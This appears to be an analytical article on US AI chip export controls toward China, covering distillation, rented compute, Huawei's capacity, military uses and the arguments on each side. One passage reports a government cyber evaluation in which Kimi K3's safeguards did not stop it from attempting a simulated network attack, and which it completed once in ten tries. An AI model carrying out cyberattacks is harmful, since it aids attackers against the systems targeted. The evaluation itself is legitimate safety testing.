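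The same formula suggests that controls on chips and blocks on distillation strengthen each other. Each halving of Chinese developers' compute sets them back about 1.6 months if they can make up half the lead by copying, and 3.25 months if they cannot copy at all. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them.

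By this measure, cutting off rented chips would widen the lead before distillation by only a little over a month, since Chinese companies rent about 1 million of their 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Moonshot fears a delay of six months or more because it rents most of the chips it trains on. The formula's estimate is smaller because it treats all of China as one developer with an average supply, but real developers cannot easily borrow each other's chips.

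### Why the cause is hard to establish

The effect of the controls on China's AI is hard to measure because nobody can observe how its AI companies would have done with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Comparing their progress over time doesn't help much, because the rules kept changing. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and some could rent nearly any chip until November 2026. They also stockpiled chips and memory whenever they expected a new control. A model released in 2025 might therefore owe its quality to chips that its developer bought before they were restricted.

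Both critics and supporters of the controls can cite Kimi K3. Critics can say that a Chinese model came close to the American frontier despite four years of restrictions. Supporters can answer that Moonshot, according to the White House, trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand, so it shows how much a developer can do with American chips when the controls leave a gap. The supporters have the stronger argument if the White House is right about the training. But even if BIS had closed the gap earlier, Moonshot might have bought Huawei chips, smuggled Nvidia ones or found a more efficient method.

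Researchers could compare companies to study the November rule's effect. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. If the effect is strong, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two in 2027. However, the crackdown on distillation came at nearly the same time and may hurt some of these companies more than others.

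### What the Chinese armed forces gain or lose

The Chinese military's interest in AI is well documented. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes research linked to the People's Liberation Army on distilling commercial models. Some of the researchers tried to avoid detection by the company whose model they were copying, and in at least one case they tried to hide the finished model's origin. BIS has also approved H200 sales to Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a company aiding the Chinese military, and Reuters reported that a university with close ties to the army has bought H200s.

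None of this shows what a military unit did with a controlled chip, or that a unit was unable to do something because it lacked one. Governments may have such evidence and keep it secret. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott telling the committee on 3 December 2026 that "our national security was jeopardized". Scott cited reports of smuggled chips and of Chinese developers using chips in other countries, which are evidence of where the compute went but not of what the Chinese military did with it.

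Cyberattacks are the exception, because testers can measure what a model can do. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

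Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would let anyone, including an army, run the model privately. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A model some months behind may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a better one that refuses to help.

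Armed forces also need far fewer chips to use a model than a company needs to train one. GLM-5.4, Z.AI's latest model, has 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of two ordinary servers with eight H100s each. Export controls can't reliably keep two servers out of a country that smugglers have supplied with several hundred thousand chips. They can limit how many copies of a model China's forces run at once and how good the next model is.

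Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about being first to build a system that matches humans at everything. If that is right, a few months' lag in the best models matters less to them than Washington assumes. The lag could still matter a great deal in fields such as finding software flaws, where the first capable model gives a large advantage, but only if defenders use the months to repair their systems. Qian asked policy people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

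### The case for denial

Supporters of denying chips to China argue that China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity, and that compute is the one input to AI where it is clearly weak. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes and distillation. If that is right, closing the loopholes should widen the gap.

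Critics of chip sales to China also dispute that the sales would hold back Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. BIS had approved roughly 880,000 chips by May 2026. If all of them matched the H200, they would add about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year.

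Selling H200s to China would take business from Huawei only if Huawei had chips it could not sell. Memory supply currently limits Huawei's production, so an H200 that enters China mostly adds to the country's compute. Beijing's import limits and its rules for state-funded data centres also protect Huawei's market whatever Washington decides. For 2026 and 2027, those who want to deny China the chips therefore have the stronger argument on this point. Their argument will weaken if Chinese memory makers expand as planned and Huawei begins to need customers.

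On a podcast in April, Jensen Huang asked why Chinese companies could not "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together", since they have cheap energy. Huawei does make up for weak chips by linking more of them, with 384 in one of its current systems and 8,192 in a planned one. But Huawei does not have ten times as many chips, and chips at opposite ends of a very large system must share crowded links. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* adds that Huang's figure for China's share of "mainstream" chips seems to count chips that are useless for training AI, such as those in cars and washing machines.

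The same article describes a compromise between selling chips freely and refusing to sell them. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, suggested a moving cap on China's total AI compute, set at 10 per cent of America's. Unlike a fixed limit, this cap would not become stricter or looser by accident. But officials would have to know how much compute China has, and published estimates for 2026 differ by nearly two million H100-equivalents.

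### The case for selling

Critics of denying China AI chips worry most about software. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that programmers use to run models on its chips, has improved for years because the best AI developers found its faults and Nvidia fixed them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. Epoch AI, which doubts that Huawei can catch up on chips this decade, thinks CANN could improve in the same way. Controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, where they find problems that Huawei can fix, and better software then attracts more developers. Many Chinese companies publish their models and methods, which would speed this up.

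The process is at an early stage, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. But software, unlike memory, is not in limited supply. If DeepSeek makes its code run well on 100,000 Ascend chips, the same code will run on the next million, and on chips that Huawei sells abroad. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a possible future in which developers outside China also adopt Chinese models and hardware. The United States would then lose some of its influence over which tools the rest of the world uses.

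*China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, said that Huawei's chips were "quickly filling the gap". This was premature, as Huawei's small share of output in 2026 shows. The article also cited Z.AI's ability to run its model on eight H20s as proof that the controls had failed, but the number of chips needed to run a model does not show how many it took to train.

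Scarce compute has also pushed Chinese developers to use it more carefully. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Such savings help a laboratory with few chips keep up but seldom let it get ahead, because a laboratory with far more chips can read about the method and use it too. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with few chips could overtake its rivals by finding better methods first, while copying their methods or training on their models' answers mainly helps it catch up.

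AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap, and overtaking it would remain difficult. A former ByteDance researcher said that the shortage of chips had led some laboratories to distil. The chip controls may therefore have kept parts of the Chinese industry dependent on American models, which is the opposite of what critics of the controls predict. If American companies now succeed in blocking distillation, they will also end that dependence.

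### What each side predicts

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The two sides should expect different results.

| | If denial works | If denial backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind than companies that use Huawei chips | Delays are short, and most companies move to Ascend |
| Gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Well above seven months | About seven months or less |
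| Huawei's output | Falls or stalls as foreign memory runs out | Grows on Chinese memory |
| Training on Chinese chips | Rare, with frequent failures | Routine for leading models |
| Developers outside China | Stay with Nvidia | Begin to write software for Ascend |

Both sides could be right at different times. Chinese models could fall further behind in 2027 while engineers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips improve Huawei's software. Huawei would benefit from that work only around 2030, when it expects to have denser chips and China expects to have much more memory. A government that cared most about the next two years would accept that trade-off, but one that expected a long competition might not.
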